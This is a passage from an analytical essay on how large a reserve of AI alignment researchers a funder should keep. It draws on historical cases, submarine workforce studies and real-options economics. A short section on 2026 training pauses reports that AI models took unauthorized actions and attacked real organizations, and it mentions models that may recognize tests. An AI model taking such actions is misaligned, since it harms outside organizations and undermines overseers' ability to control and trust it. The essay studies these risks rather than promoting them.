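Baltimore's experience also suggests that New York might have avoided some of its tuberculosis cases. Baltimore expanded supervised treatment to the whole city in 1981, and its tuberculosis rate fell 81% between 1978 and 1992, even though HIV, which makes tuberculosis much more likely, was spreading there too. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the account comes from people involved in Baltimore's program and the two cities differed in other ways. *Essential Components of a Public Health Tuberculosis Prevention, Control, and Elimination Program* attributes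 the national resurgence to HIV, immigration and poor infection control as well as to funding cuts.

New York later cut the program again. TB Online reports that by 2014 its funding had fallen by more than half, to about $23 million. The city confirmed 839 cases in 2024, up 24% from 2023, according to The Floating Hospital's *TB's New Urgency in New York*. That is far below the 1992 peak of 3,811. Most of the 2024 patients were born outside the United States, so the cuts may explain little of the rise.

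### Britain's Ten Year Rule

After the First World War, Britain set a figure for how much warning it would have of another great war. In August 1919 the Cabinet told the armed forces to plan their budgets on the assumption that the British Empire would fight no great war for ten years. The government wanted to cut spending, and the assumption, later called the Ten Year Rule, gave the Treasury a reason to refuse requests for money.

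Under the Ten Year Rule, British defence planners assumed that no major war would begin for ten years. In 1928 ministers made the rule renew itself every day until somebody cancelled it, so in 1931 the assumed warning time was still ten years. An AI funder could make the same mistake by assuming each year that it would have five years' notice if alignment proved hard.

The Cabinet dropped the rule in early 1932, after Japan had attacked Manchuria and Shanghai. The Second World War began in September 1939, so Britain had about seven and a half years' warning, and it took more than two of those years to decide what to do. According to The National Archives' *Extract from a review dated 1935 covering defence policy, 1923-1935*, the heads of the armed forces reported serious deficiencies in every service, and an official committee recommended drawing up a program to fix the worst of them. The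 group that drew up the program did not start until November 1933. It reported in February 1934, and the Cabinet debated the report from May to July, according to Gibbs's official history, *Grand Strategy*.

British spending on the armed forces rose slowly at first, but it grew from £113.9 million in 1934–35 to £382.5 million in 1938–39. Engelsberg Ideas' *The fourth arm of defence* calls this the largest peacetime increase in British economic history. Ministers also tried to rearm without disrupting ordinary business, and in 1936 they delayed completion of an air force expansion plan by six months for this reason.

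| Stage of rearmament | Date | Time since the rule ended |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet drops the rule | Early 1932 | |
| Work on the first program begins | November 1933 | About 20 months |
| Cabinet finishes debating the program | July 1934 | About 28 months |
| War begins | September 1939 | About seven and a half years |

The rule was only partly to blame. Historians now think it had little effect on military budgets before the mid-1920s. Cancelling it also did not mean that everyone had accepted the danger. During the delay after 1932, Britain was in an economic depression and taking part in a disarmament conference, and Gibbs argues that the later policy of appeasing Germany had wide public support and that the military chiefs largely agreed with it.

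Waiting also had an advantage, since fighter planes bought in 1932 would have been obsolete by 1940. Some alignment methods would age just as badly. But building the newer planes depended on designers who had kept working through those years, and a country that had closed its aircraft industry in 1919 would have had none.

In both historical cases, the longest avoidable delay came between the first clear warnings and a funded plan. The growth table leaves out that delay, so its figures are closer to a minimum than an average. With a five-year delay like New York's, even a core of 200 that then doubled every year would take more than six years to reach 600.

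### Whether a pause could buy the time

Warning time is partly under human control. If AI developers stopped or slowed their work after a reversal, people would need solutions later, and a dispersed field would have longer to recover. A long enough pause could make up for having no core of researchers. This is a serious objection to the case for keeping one, because two leading companies did pause some of their work in summer 2026.

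OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August. Anthropic says it paused its riskier training environments and, for a time, hacking tests of unreleased models. By the end of August it had restarted most of this work, although some environments stayed off until people could review them by hand. Nolan describes a broader pause, in which Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks.

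These pauses show that a company will give up some speed for safety when it has a strong enough reason. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, Anthropic had argued that it would have no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its own safeguards. A few months of experience changed its position.

The pauses were much too short to rebuild a research field, but nobody intended them for that. Anthropic told Axios that it needed time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, which experienced engineers can do in weeks. A core of 60 researchers would need a pause of more than three years to grow to 600, even if it doubled every year.

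A three-year pause would probably have to cover the whole industry, since a company that stopped alone would fall behind its competitors. Both companies have supported some kind of coordination, and Anthropic says the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" as soon as possible. As of late August no such mechanism existed, and Axios observed that neither company was stopping. Stopping training would also not address the problem if the misaligned models were already in use.

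Somebody also has to notice a reason to pause. Both companies acted after their models had attacked real organizations. If alignment proved hard without causing a visible incident, researchers would have to persuade managers that the good results were misleading before a pause would start.

A pause is worth having even if it lasts only a year. A one-year pause covers more than half of the rebuild time for a core of 200 researchers that doubles every year, but less than a third for a core of 60. A pause and a core therefore work better together than either does alone.

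A company would also need its core alignment staff to end the pause. During Anthropic's April freeze on its training environments, staff who knew what a faulty environment looked like had to re-certify each one before the company could use it again. If a company paused because its models had become misaligned and it no longer employed anyone who could test for misalignment, its managers would have to pick a restart date without knowing whether the problem was fixed.

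## How large a standing core to keep as insurance

The fifth premise in the argument for keeping research capacity is that a standing core costs less than the loss it would prevent. Whether it does depends on the core's size. Five researchers would be cheap but might not be able to restart the field, while paying all 600 would mean not letting the field shrink. The best-documented attempt to size such a core was for nuclear submarine designers.

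### The US Navy's gap in submarine design

For half a century the US Navy always had a new nuclear submarine to design. By the mid-2000s it had nearly finished designing the Virginia class and did not need to start its next design, a replacement for its ballistic-missile submarines, until about 2014. Some of the designers' skills, such as making a submarine quiet, have little use elsewhere, and about a tenth of the technical skills take ten years of practice to learn. In 2005 the Navy asked RAND, a non-profit research organization, to compare the cost of keeping the designers through the gap with the cost of letting them go.

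*Sustaining U.S. Nuclear Submarine Design Capabilities* (RAND, 2007) looked for the cheapest minimum number of staff to keep at the two shipyards that could design nuclear submarines. The researchers simulated each yard's workforce quarter by quarter, comparing the work due with the people available and estimating how many staff the yard would hire, lay off or lose to retirement. New staff work more slowly and take up their mentors' time, so a yard that had shrunk would fall behind schedule. The researchers assumed that each 1% added to the schedule would add 1% to the cost of the design. They repeated the simulation with different minimum numbers of staff and compared the costs.

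| | Electric Boat | Newport News |
|---|---|---|
| Delay if the yard keeps no extra designers | About 3 years | About 7 years |
| Cheapest workforce to keep | 800 | 1,050 |
| Cost of keeping it through the gap | $600 million | $900 million |
| Cost of the gap and the new design together | $3.5 billion | $3.7 billion |
| Cost of the new design if the yard keeps no extra designers | $3.9 billion | $5.8 billion |
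| Saving from keeping the core | 10% | 36% |

Schank, Arena and colleagues (2007) point out in a short summary of the study, *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines*, that these workforces include people who would have had other work anyway. Electric Boat already expected enough work for at least 400 designers and engineers, so keeping 800 meant paying for up to 400 it did not otherwise need, at roughly $200,000 each per year.

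At both yards, the cheapest number of staff to keep was about the smallest that avoided any delay. A yard that kept fewer would spend years rebuilding, while one that kept more would pay for designers who made no difference to the schedule. Above about 1,400 people, it would have been cheaper for Electric Boat to keep no extra staff.

For any start of the next design between 2009 and 2018, the best core size for Electric Boat was 750 to 850 people, although each extra year of waiting added about $100 million to the cost. The amount of design work mattered much more. For most start dates, a design that took 30% more work needed a core about 30% larger.

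The shipyards supplied the figures on hiring, training and productivity, and they would have received the money for any core, so they had a reason to make rebuilding look slow. But the study may have underestimated how much a core would save, because it assumed that design costs grow about as fast as the schedule. That was true of the two smoothest of four earlier programs, but the Seawolf class took 107% longer than planned and cost 212% more.

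RAND also preferred a longer design schedule to an idle core. The Navy could begin the new design in 2009 and spread it over 20 years instead of 15, so that the designers would practice by working on the actual submarine. This came out 17% cheaper than the best core at Electric Boat and 22% cheaper than the best one at Newport News, but it risked producing a submarine that was out of date when it sailed.

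The researchers excluded staff who supported existing submarines from the base for rebuilding. Both shipyards believed that designers who spent more than a year on that work began to lose their skill at designing new submarines. If the same is true of alignment, the people who monitor today's products would add little to a core meant for future systems.

### Britain's core, and the Astute

RAND had studied the same problem for the British government in 2005 and arrived at a core of about 200 people, costing perhaps £15 million a year. Its researchers interviewed people from earlier programs and estimated how many specialists were needed to preserve each skill, rather than looking for the cheapest core. Some specialties needed only a few people, while marine engineering and systems engineering needed about two dozen each.

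The British and American results are closer than they look, because American submarines take far more work to design. The British study's estimate for the next design was about 11 million hours, compared with 35 million in the American study. Per million design hours, the British core is 18 people and the American cores are 23 and 30. Several researchers worked on both studies, so the agreement is not fully independent.

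Britain had already been through a gap between submarine classes. Its earlier classes of nuclear submarine had come eight to ten years apart, but the Navy expected to accept the first Astute-class submarine 16 years after the first of the previous class. Between the late 1980s and the mid-1990s, the Ministry of Defence also let its design staff dwindle as it handed responsibility to private companies. By 2005 the Astute was three years late and almost $2 billion over budget, and at one point the builders had to stop work until the designers caught up.

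It is hard to tell how much of this the gap caused. RAND warned in 2005 that its effect would be difficult to separate from those of other factors, including frequent changes of management at the shipbuilder. By 2011, when construction was further along, Schank, Lacroix and colleagues were firmer. They concluded in *Learning from Experience* that the ministry and the industry had both greatly underestimated the effects of the gap and of shifting responsibilities to the private sector. But the American Seawolf overran by a larger percentage than the Astute, even though its designers had come straight from other submarines. A country can badly mismanage a submarine even with an experienced workforce, so the Astute is weaker evidence for keeping a core than its overruns suggest.

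Pung, Smallman and colleagues (2008), in *Sustaining Key Skills in the UK Naval Industry*, found that the UK Ministry of Defence had taken skills into account in its plans but would probably still have to change the plans or add work to them. A U.S. Naval Institute article (2012) concludes more generally that submarine skills fade unless people deliberately maintain them.

The Navy knew it would need another submarine and was unsure only about when. A funder of alignment research does not know whether a reversal will come, so any calculation for alignment has to include the chance that nobody will ever need the core.

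### A formula for alignment

The following model is an illustration. It shows how the size of a core depends on a few quantities, none of which anyone has measured. Suppose that

- n is the number of researchers in the core, and c is what each costs per year;
- p is the chance, each year, that alignment proves hard;
- N is the number of researchers needed if that happens;
- T is the time the field takes to double in size;
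- L is the loss for each year that the field spends growing to N.

Growing from n to N takes T × log₂(N/n) years, as in the earlier calculation of rebuild time. The expected cost per year is then

c × n + p × L × T × log₂(N/n).

The core itself costs c × n, and the rest is the expected cost of delay. One more researcher adds c to the bill and shortens the rebuild by about T / (n × ln 2) years, where ln 2 is about 0.69. The core should grow until the extra researcher costs exactly as much as the delay they prevent, which happens when

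n = p × L × T / (c × ln 2).

If this gives more than N, the answer is simply N, because nobody needs a core larger than the full field.

This example assumes a 5% chance of reversal each year, a field that can double every year, and a yearly cost of $1 million per researcher for salary, computing and overheads. If each year of delay loses $1 billion, the core with the lowest expected total cost is 50 / 0.69, or about 72 people. The table shows what other sizes would cost if the field eventually needed 600 researchers.

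| Core | Years to reach 600 | Cost of core per year | Expected cost of delay per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.9 | $10 million | $295 million | $305 million |
| 36 | 4.1 | $36 million | $203 million | $239 million |
| 72 | 3.1 | $72 million | $153 million | $225 million |
| 144 | 2.1 | $144 million | $103 million | $247 million |
| 300 | 1.0 | $300 million | $50 million | $350 million |
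| 600 | 0 | $600 million | $0 | $600 million |

The total cost changes little near its lowest point. A funder who kept a core half the ideal size would pay about 6% more than necessary, and one who kept a core twice the ideal size would pay about 10% more, so getting the size right to within a factor of two is good enough.

The formula for n does not include the number of researchers eventually needed. Expanding the core from 72 people to 144 saves one doubling, whether the target is 600 or 6,000. A funder therefore doesn't have to estimate how large the field would need to become, as long as it is larger than the core.

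### What drives the answer

The size of the core is proportional to p, L and T, and it falls as researchers become more expensive. With a loss of $10 billion a year instead of $1 billion, the formula gives about 720 people, so if 600 are enough, the field should not shrink at all. The next table keeps the doubling time at one year and the cost at $1 million, and shows in brackets the result without the limit of 600.

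| Yearly chance of reversal | Loss of $100 million per year | Loss of $1 billion per year | Loss of $10 billion per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 14 | 144 |
| 5% | 7 | 72 | 600 (721) |
| 20% | 29 | 289 | 600 (2,885) |

A field that grows more slowly needs a larger core. If the field doubled every three years, as it appears to have done between 2022 and 2025, the core would need to be 216 instead of 72. At that rate, doubling the core would remove three years of delay. Going from 400 designers to 800 removed about as much in the submarine study, although submarine design and alignment research have little else in common.

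The 5% a year is a guess, but it is close to what the person in an earlier example would use. That person had seen good audits and still gave a 44% chance that alignment would fail once people could no longer check the work. If the risk is the same each year for ten years, that is about 5.6% a year. Someone who put the chance at 10% over the same ten years would use about 1% a year and keep a fifth as many researchers.

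### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts every year of rebuilding as a loss because it assumes that people need solutions on the day of the reversal. With some warning, the first years of rebuilding would cause no loss. If the field had two years' warning and doubled every year, a core of 150 could reach 600 just in time, and a larger core would be unnecessary. The best size is then the smaller of the formula's answer and the smallest core that can finish rebuilding in time. Similarly, the cheapest workforce in the submarine study was about the smallest one that avoided a delay.

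A smaller core would also notice a reversal later. The earlier discussion of warning time used guesses of seven months for 200 researchers and two years for 60, which roughly fit a delay of 120 / n years for a core of n researchers. If each year of that delay also adds a loss of L, the best core size rises from 72 to about 120. The argument for a core is therefore stronger if its members spend some of their time looking for evidence that alignment is harder than it looked.

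Half a field is also more useful than none, while the formula counts the full loss until the last researcher is in place. Suppose instead that the loss shrinks in proportion as the field grows, so that 300 researchers out of 600 would prevent half of it. The best core is then

1 / (c × ln 2 / (p × L × T) + 1 / N).

The table compares the effects of these changes.

| Assumption | Core if a year's delay costs $1 billion | Core if a year's delay costs $10 billion |
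|---|---|---|
| Original formula | 72 | 600 |
| Two years' warning | 72 | 150 |
| Four years' warning | 38 | 38 |
| Small cores notice later | About 120 | 600 |
| Each new researcher reduces the loss | 64 | About 330 |

With four years' warning, the core falls to 38 even when the stakes are ten times higher. Someone confident of long warning therefore has a good reason to keep a small core, even if they think the danger is large. But the warning has to be long enough for the field as it would be by then, including the time people take to accept the evidence and find the money.

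The formula also doesn't account for how good the researchers are. A core of 72 might let the field double every year if each member can mentor newcomers, but perhaps not if none has ever supervised anyone. The formula also adds together people from different subjects, whereas Britain's submarine study counted the specialists needed for each skill. If alignment has six specialties that newcomers could not easily learn from people in the others, a core of 72 split evenly has only 12 people in each, about as many as worked on AI control in 2025. A funder could set a minimum for each specialty, then check whether the total is far from the formula's result.

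The calculation leaves out the value of the research the core would do while it waited. If each researcher produced results worth $500,000 a year, the net cost of the insurance would fall to $500,000 per person a year, and the best core size would double to 144. This is perhaps the most important omission for anyone who thinks alignment work is already improving products.

### Models of when to spend

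Economists and funders have asked the related question of how much AI safety money to spend now and how much to save. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) imagined a single funder with about $4 billion for reducing the risks of AGI. Each year the funder chooses how much to spend on research and how much on influence over the companies and governments that shape AI. The rest earns interest.

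In the model, research and influence accumulate over time but can also lose value, for example when old research stops being relevant. Together they determine how prepared the world is. The chance of success rises with preparation along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Because the funder doesn't know when AGI will arrive, the model weights the chance of success in each possible year by the chance that AGI arrives then, and a computer finds the spending plan with the best overall odds.

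The table shows the average share of its money that the funder would spend each year between 2022 and 2030 under the best plan. The columns give the date by which AGI had a 50% chance of arriving.

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

The bottom row shows ranges because the article gives different figures for those cases in different places. Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were then spending at most 3% a year and concluded that this was too little in almost every case.

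Their results do not support spending little when the problem looks easy. With AGI expected around 2050 and an easy problem, the best plan spends 15% of $4 billion, or $600 million a year. About half goes to research, which would pay for 300 people at $1 million each. For the two later dates, the best plan spends more on an easy problem than on a hard one, probably because modest spending can reach the steep part of the curve when the problem is easy. When it is hard, the funder has to save first.

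Even an easy problem in this model is still unsolved, though, and the funder knows from the start how difficult it is. Because no new evidence changes the funder's mind, the model can't represent a case where alignment looks easy and later proves hard. Cook and Corlouer did test spending plans across many sets of assumptions at once, and the plans that did well under most of them also called for more spending than funders were doing at the time.

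The closest the model comes to a reversal is a "fire alarm", when the funder learns that AGI is about to arrive and can spend heavily before it does. An alarm that let the funder spend 10% of the money over six months raised the plan's score by 36%, and one that gave a year's notice and let it spend 20% raised the score by 56%. If the funder could count on an alarm, the best plan was to spend more beforehand. At least with the inputs used, money held for an emergency is evidently not a substitute for earlier research.

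They stress that these inputs are guesses. The imagined fortune was also less secure than it looked, because the article named the FTX Foundation among the important funders, and the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt the following month.

One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* noticed that the heaviest spending came after the year in which AGI was most likely to arrive, and thought this was so counterintuitive that it might count against the whole model. The commenter also thought the 2% yearly discount for other disasters was far too high.

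Expecting AGI too late also hurts a funder more than expecting it too soon. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, calculated that a funder who was wrongly almost certain of a later date would do 40% better after correcting both the date and the spending plan. For a funder who had wrongly expected AGI soon, the gain was 20%. If the same holds for reversals, which nobody has shown, expecting too much warning would hurt a funder more than expecting too little.

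None of these models explicitly includes mentors or training routes. They treat research as something a funder can buy at a price that depends on how much has already been done. They are useful for deciding how fast to spend, but much less useful for deciding how many people to keep.

### When the inputs are guesses

One objection to the sizing formula is that the probability p and the loss L are guesses. A critic could choose 1% and $100 million and justify keeping one person, while an enthusiast could choose 20% and $10 billion and justify keeping the whole field. A formula that can support either answer might seem worse than none, because it makes a guess look like a calculation.

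A funder can still run the formula backwards and judge only whether the expected loss, p × L, exceeds a threshold. If the field doubles every year, a core of 60 is worth keeping when p × L is at least 60 × $1 million × 0.69, or about $42 million a year. The threshold is about $139 million for a core of 200 and about $416 million for a core of 600. If a year's delay would cost $10 billion, a core of 60 pays for itself as long as the yearly chance of reversal is above roughly one in 240. Two people whose estimates of p differ by a factor of ten may both put it above that level.

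A harder problem is that the size of the core is very sensitive to high guesses about L. The expected cost of delay is proportional to L, so someone who is unsure about L should use its average. Equal odds of $1 billion and $10 billion give an average of $5.5 billion and a core of about 400, much closer to what the higher figure requires. A 99% chance of $1 billion and a 1% chance of $1 trillion give an average of about $11 billion and a core of nearly 800, eleven times the core for $1 billion alone.

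Including the risk of human extinction makes the estimate even less certain. If each year of delay adds a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people, and each life is valued at $1 million, the expected loss is $8 billion a year. If the added chance is one in a thousand, the expected loss is $8 trillion a year, and the formula without a limit gives a core of 577,000 researchers. No evidence from 2026 can show which of those probabilities is closer to the truth.

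*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, another model of spending on AI safety, ran into the same problem. An early version gave no value to money left over after AGI arrived, and under some conditions its answer was to spend the entire budget. This was partly because it left out the money's other uses. A revised version that gave leftover money some value still favored spending faster when AGI was closer, but no longer favored spending so heavily.

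The sizing formula needs the same correction. The cost of a researcher, c, should include the good they would have done elsewhere, including in other fields that try to prevent disasters. If an alignment researcher could do $9 million of good a year in another field, c would be $10 million instead of $1 million, and the core of 72 would shrink to seven. Anyone who counts extreme losses in favor of an alignment core has to count them in favor of the alternatives too. That makes it hard to use extreme losses to justify a core of whatever size one likes, though the funder then has another uncertain number to estimate.

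The limit N also rules out the most absurd results. If 600 people could do the necessary work, no loss is large enough to justify paying 577,000 people to stand by. The version of the formula in which each new researcher reduces the loss has a similar effect, because the last few people added to a nearly complete field prevent very little of it.

People also disagree about what a year of delay would involve. If developers kept going while the field regrew, L would be the added risk of a disaster. If they paused, L would be the benefits people lost by waiting. Bostrom (2026), a philosopher writing from the standpoint of people alive today, compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. On that view, a long pause would be very harmful because people would die who might have been saved, so a core that shortened the pause would be worth more. Bostrom often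 favors moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. A brief pause would leave no time to train new alignment researchers, so the people working on alignment during it would have to be trained before it began.

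## When to keep, mothball or close a research program

The formula for the size of a core assumed a fixed yearly chance of a reversal, but a funder can review the evidence each year and may learn something new. A simple cost-benefit calculation leaves out the value of being able to decide later, which economists call a real option. That value can be large when closing a program is costly to undo and new evidence is still arriving.

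### The value of waiting

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, explains the idea with an imaginary factory that costs $800 to build and then makes one widget a year forever, at no further cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will either rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal odds, and then stay there. The interest rate is 10%.

At the average price, the factory's output is worth $1,100 today, so building it now for $800 earns $300. A firm that waits a year can choose to build only if the price rises, which gives it an even chance of paying $800 for a factory worth $1,650. Its average profit is then $425 next year, or $386 in today's money. Waiting is better by $86, even though the firm loses a year of sales.

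The firm would gain nothing by waiting if it could sell the factory back for $800, or if it learned nothing during the year. Closing a research program is like building the factory, because the decision is hard to reverse and the funder may soon know more.

### Dixit's two thresholds

In 1989 the economist Avinash Dixit published a model that covers both entering a market and leaving it. A firm inside the market earns revenue P each year and pays running costs C. Revenue wanders unpredictably, and the size of its usual yearly percentage change is its volatility. Entering costs I, leaving costs E, and the interest rate is r. A firm that ignored the uncertainty would use two simple rules:

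enter when P > C + r × I

leave when P < C − r × E

Dixit added the value of being able to switch. If g is the expected growth of revenue, the firm is worth

outside the market: A × P^a

inside the market: P / (r − g) − C / r + B × P^(−b)

The term with A is the value of the option to enter, which grows as revenue rises. The term with B is the value of the option to leave, which is greatest when revenue is low. The exponents a and b depend on the interest rate, growth and volatility.

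Four conditions then determine A, B and the two thresholds. Being inside must be worth I more than being outside at the entry threshold, and E less at the exit threshold. At each threshold, a small change in revenue must also change both values at the same rate, or the firm could do better by switching slightly earlier or later.

A firm that leaves as soon as it loses money avoids a small loss but gives up a position that it would have to pay the entry cost I to recover, so it should tolerate some losses. A firm outside the market should wait for a comfortable margin, because it might regret entering. Between the exit and entry thresholds, a firm stays where it is, whether in the market or out of it, an effect called hysteresis. More volatility moves the thresholds further apart, because a recovery could be larger and the firm can still leave if things get worse.

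*Oversupply of Offshore Drilling Rigs and Optimal Strategy*, by Martin and Brandão, applied this kind of model to drillships, which oil companies rent by the day. Rents collapsed after oil prices fell in 2014. Idling a ship costs about $2 million and saves about $40 million a year, but bringing it back costs $60 million. The table gives the yearly revenue at which an owner should idle a working ship or bring back an idle one, ignoring the option to scrap it. The first row comes from the simple rules.

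| Yearly volatility of revenue | Idle the ship below | Bring it back above |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | $40.1 million | $43.2 million |
| 10% | $32.9 million | $53.1 million |
| 20% | $29.2 million | $61.1 million |
| 40% | $24.5 million | $76.9 million |

### A third state

In their 1994 textbook, Dixit and Robert Pindyck added mothballing to the model. A mothballed project earns nothing and pays a small upkeep M, but reopening it costs less than starting again. Its value is

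D × P^a + G × P^(−b) − M / r

The first term is the value of the option to reopen, the second is the value of the option to scrap, and the last is the cost of upkeep forever.

With all the states included, Martin and Brandão calculated that an owner should buy a new drillship when rents reach about $384,000 a day and bring back an idle one at $203,000. The owner should idle a working ship when rents fall to $69,000 and scrap an idle one at $61,000. In late 2018 the average rent, adjusted for days without work, was about $114,000 a day, less than the $125,000 it costs to run a ship. By these thresholds, an owner should have kept a working ship running at a loss and left an idle one idle.

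Mothballing pays only under fairly narrow conditions. An idle drillship cost about $5.5 million a year to maintain. Scrapping it would have been better if upkeep had exceeded roughly $7 million a year, if reactivation had cost more than about $85 million, or if volatility had been below about 30%. These thresholds assume that rents stay the same on average, but Martin and Brandão's data showed rents falling by about 14% a year. An owner who expected that decline to continue should scrap sooner.

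In *Hysteresis due to irreversible exit*, Guerra, Kort and colleagues found, surprisingly, that a firm still operating but close to shutting down for good may be right to mothball if the price of its product rises. Similarly, slightly worrying news could be a reason for a research program on the verge of closure to shrink to a skeleton staff instead of closing, without being a reason to expand.

### What owners actually do

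*When are real options exercised?* (Moel and Tufano, 1999) followed 285 North American gold mines from 1988 to 1997. The price of gold and its volatility affected closures much as real options theory predicts. The study also found strong evidence of hysteresis, a tendency for open mines to stay open and closed mines to stay closed. Of the 213 mines that closed at least once, only 26 reopened. That figure makes price-driven closures look more permanent than they are, because many mines had run out of ore or closed for other reasons unrelated to price. Owners blamed low gold prices for 86 closures, and ten reopenings were for economic reasons. Many closures also came in 1997, too late for any reopening to appear in the data.

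Closures also depended on how well the owner's other mines and businesses were doing, which has nothing to do with the mine's own value. OpenAI's Superalignment team closed for similar reasons.

O'Brien and Folta (2009), in *Sunk costs, uncertainty and market exit*, found that uncertainty discourages companies from leaving an industry only when entering and leaving are expensive. They argue that managers are often sensible to consider past spending, although textbooks call this the sunk cost fallacy. A donor may be right to keep an alignment program because rebuilding it would cost another $300 million, but would be mistaken to keep it because it has already cost that much.

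Owners also copy each other. *Real Option Exercise*, by Décaire, Gilje and Taillard, found that peers' decisions mattered as much as volatility in firms' natural gas investments. Copying can be sensible there because a neighbor's well gives information about the gas underground. Other funders learn much less from a funder's decision to leave alignment if that funder read the same audits they did.

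### One program, three choices

Suppose keeping an alignment program costs 10 and yields 100 if alignment proves hard. Closing it costs nothing. Reopening costs 60 and, because the work comes late, yields only 70. If p is the chance that alignment proves hard, the choices are worth

keep: 100p − 10

close: (70 − 60) × p = 10p

Keeping the program is better when 90p is greater than 10, which means p is above about 11%. At 10%, 90p is 9, so closing is slightly better.

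Suppose the funder pays the 10 in two halves, and the result of an experiment arrives between the two payments. If alignment is going to prove hard, the experiment has an 80% chance of a bad result. If not, it has a 10% chance of a false alarm. If the funder starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that alignment will prove hard, a bad result raises that to 47% and a good result lowers it to 2.4%. The funder can pay the second half after a bad result and close the program after a good one.

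| Plan, starting from a 10% chance | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Keep the program throughout | 0 |
| Close it now | 1 |
| Keep it until the result, then decide | 2.35 |

With this experiment ahead, keeping the program for now is better whenever p is above 8%, instead of 11%.

The experiment is of no use to a funder who has already closed the program. Even if a bad result put the chance of needing the program at 47%, reopening would cost 60 and return only about 33 on average, so the funder would wait until the need was certain. A funder whose program was still open would keep it open after the same result.

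Waiting has no advantage if the informative evidence arrives only when the research is needed, and the threshold returns to one in nine. Someone who expects alignment to fail suddenly, without useful warning, should give little weight to option value and rely on the simple expected-value calculation.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a mothballed program costs 3 to maintain and 25 to reopen, and that its work is worth 85 because it comes only a little late. Mothballing is then worth 60p − 3. Without the experiment, it is better than closing when p is above 6% and better than keeping when p is below 17.5%.

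The best choice depends mostly on the cost of rebuilding. If late work were worthless, the original threshold would fall only from 11% to 10%, because reopening gains so little. But if reopening cost 10 and yielded 90, a funder should keep the program only when p is above 50%. Training fixes may be close to that case, since a good machine-learning researcher might learn to make them within months. Evaluation is probably closer to the original numbers. Sødal's *Entry, Exit and Scrapping Decisions with Investment Lags* (2001) extended Dixit's model to cover a delay between deciding and operating. The example accounts for that delay only by lowering the yield.

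A company should sometimes abandon research even while it still expects a profit. Weeds (1999), in *‘Reverse Hysteresis’*, found that this happens when starting and stopping are cheap and discoveries come quickly. A company that makes its discovery in a weak market has to sell it cheaply, so it may do better to stop and resume when the market recovers. The argument is weaker for alignment research, because its results aren't sold in a one-time sale. But it does apply to fixes that will be out of date before anyone needs them, if researchers could produce the later version just as quickly.

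### What counts as news

An observation counts as news here if it could move the estimate of p across a threshold. One more clean audit rarely counts, because under the earlier guesses about audits it lowers p only from 10% to about 9%. The experiment in the example is much more informative because a bad result is eight times as likely if alignment will prove hard as if it won't.

The most useful evidence would come from models whose work people can no longer check, since most of the disagreement is about them. It is hard to tell whether such work is sound. Researchers could partly test this by having reviewers check work on tasks that are too hard for them but whose answers the experimenters know, then counting the errors that the reviewers and their AI monitors miss. A steep rise in missed errors as models improved would be a bad sign, even if ordinary audits still found no problems.

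Hubinger's proposed experiment of training small models on long projects would be informative whatever the result. The same is true of evidence that shows whether models are better trained or only better at recognizing tests, such as transcripts of ordinary work in which the model had no reason to suspect a test.

A change in how companies use AI can affect this decision before anything goes wrong. If a developer begins releasing systems whose work nobody can review, past good audits become weaker evidence about those systems. The average estimate of p might not change, but the uncertainty around it grows, and in Dixit's model greater uncertainty is a reason to be slower to close a program.

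### Where the comparison with mines breaks down

The owner of a closed gold mine can still look up the price of gold, but much of the evidence about how hard alignment is comes from the research program itself. A funder who closes the program may therefore also cancel the experiment that would have shown whether to reopen it. This makes keeping the program open more valuable than the mining models imply. However, the researchers who produce this evidence have an interest in the program continuing, so a funder has reason to want some of the experiments repeated by people whose jobs do not depend on the result.

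Skill also decays while a program is mothballed, whereas in the drillship model reactivation costs the same after one year as after twenty. In the example, mothballing beats closing by 50p, minus the upkeep of 3. If the 50 halves every three years, as specialist skill does in the earlier guess, then at p = 10% mothballing beats closing only if the need arises within a little over two years.

Maintaining an idle drillship costs about 12% as much as running it, but a researcher paid 12% of a salary would take another job. There may therefore be no cheap way to preserve research skill. A mothballed program would have to keep a smaller group employed full time, or rely on people who do related work and have agreed to return.

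The plan to keep the program until the experiment's results arrive has the same weakness. In the example, the experiment has an 83% chance of a good result, which would lead the funder to close the program. Researchers who know this will look for other jobs before then. If their departures cut what the program could yield from 100 to below about 83, the plan is no better than closing now. A funder who wants to keep the option open may have to promise some researchers work whatever the experiment finds, which makes waiting more expensive.

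### The option on other problems

Money spent on alignment is also hard to recover. Pindyck counts the value of being able to use the resources elsewhere as part of the cost of an irreversible investment, so a project must be worth at least its price plus that value. A funder who saves the 10 could spend it next year on a problem that has become urgent, such as a new pandemic threat.

Suppose such a problem has a 20% chance of appearing, and that the 10 would do 60 worth of good if it appears and 10 if it doesn't. The money is then worth 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 10 = 20 on average. Keeping the alignment program therefore costs 20, and keeping it beats closing only when p is above 22%. If the costs of mothballing and of waiting for the experiment also double, closing is the best choice for someone who puts p at 10%.

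This is a good argument against paying now for alignment resources that could be bought later, such as computing power. It is a weaker argument against keeping experienced people, because research skill can't be saved the way money can. The 60 may also be too high. An emergency in another field would also require experienced people, and if nobody had kept a core of them there, the field would be just as slow to rebuild once the money arrived.

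Alignment and biosecurity could both need the reserve at the same time, because AI systems capable enough to make alignment hard might also help people make biological weapons. Any part of the reserve used for one would be unavailable for the other.

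## Ways to keep a small research capacity ready to grow

Research skill fades when nobody uses it, so a funder who wants to keep some in reserve has to give people something to practice on. A program for this should preserve tacit skill, its members should be likely to notice if alignment turns out to be hard, and it should be able to grow quickly once they do. Governments and research funders have tried such programs outside AI, at costs from a few hundred thousand dollars a year to several billion.

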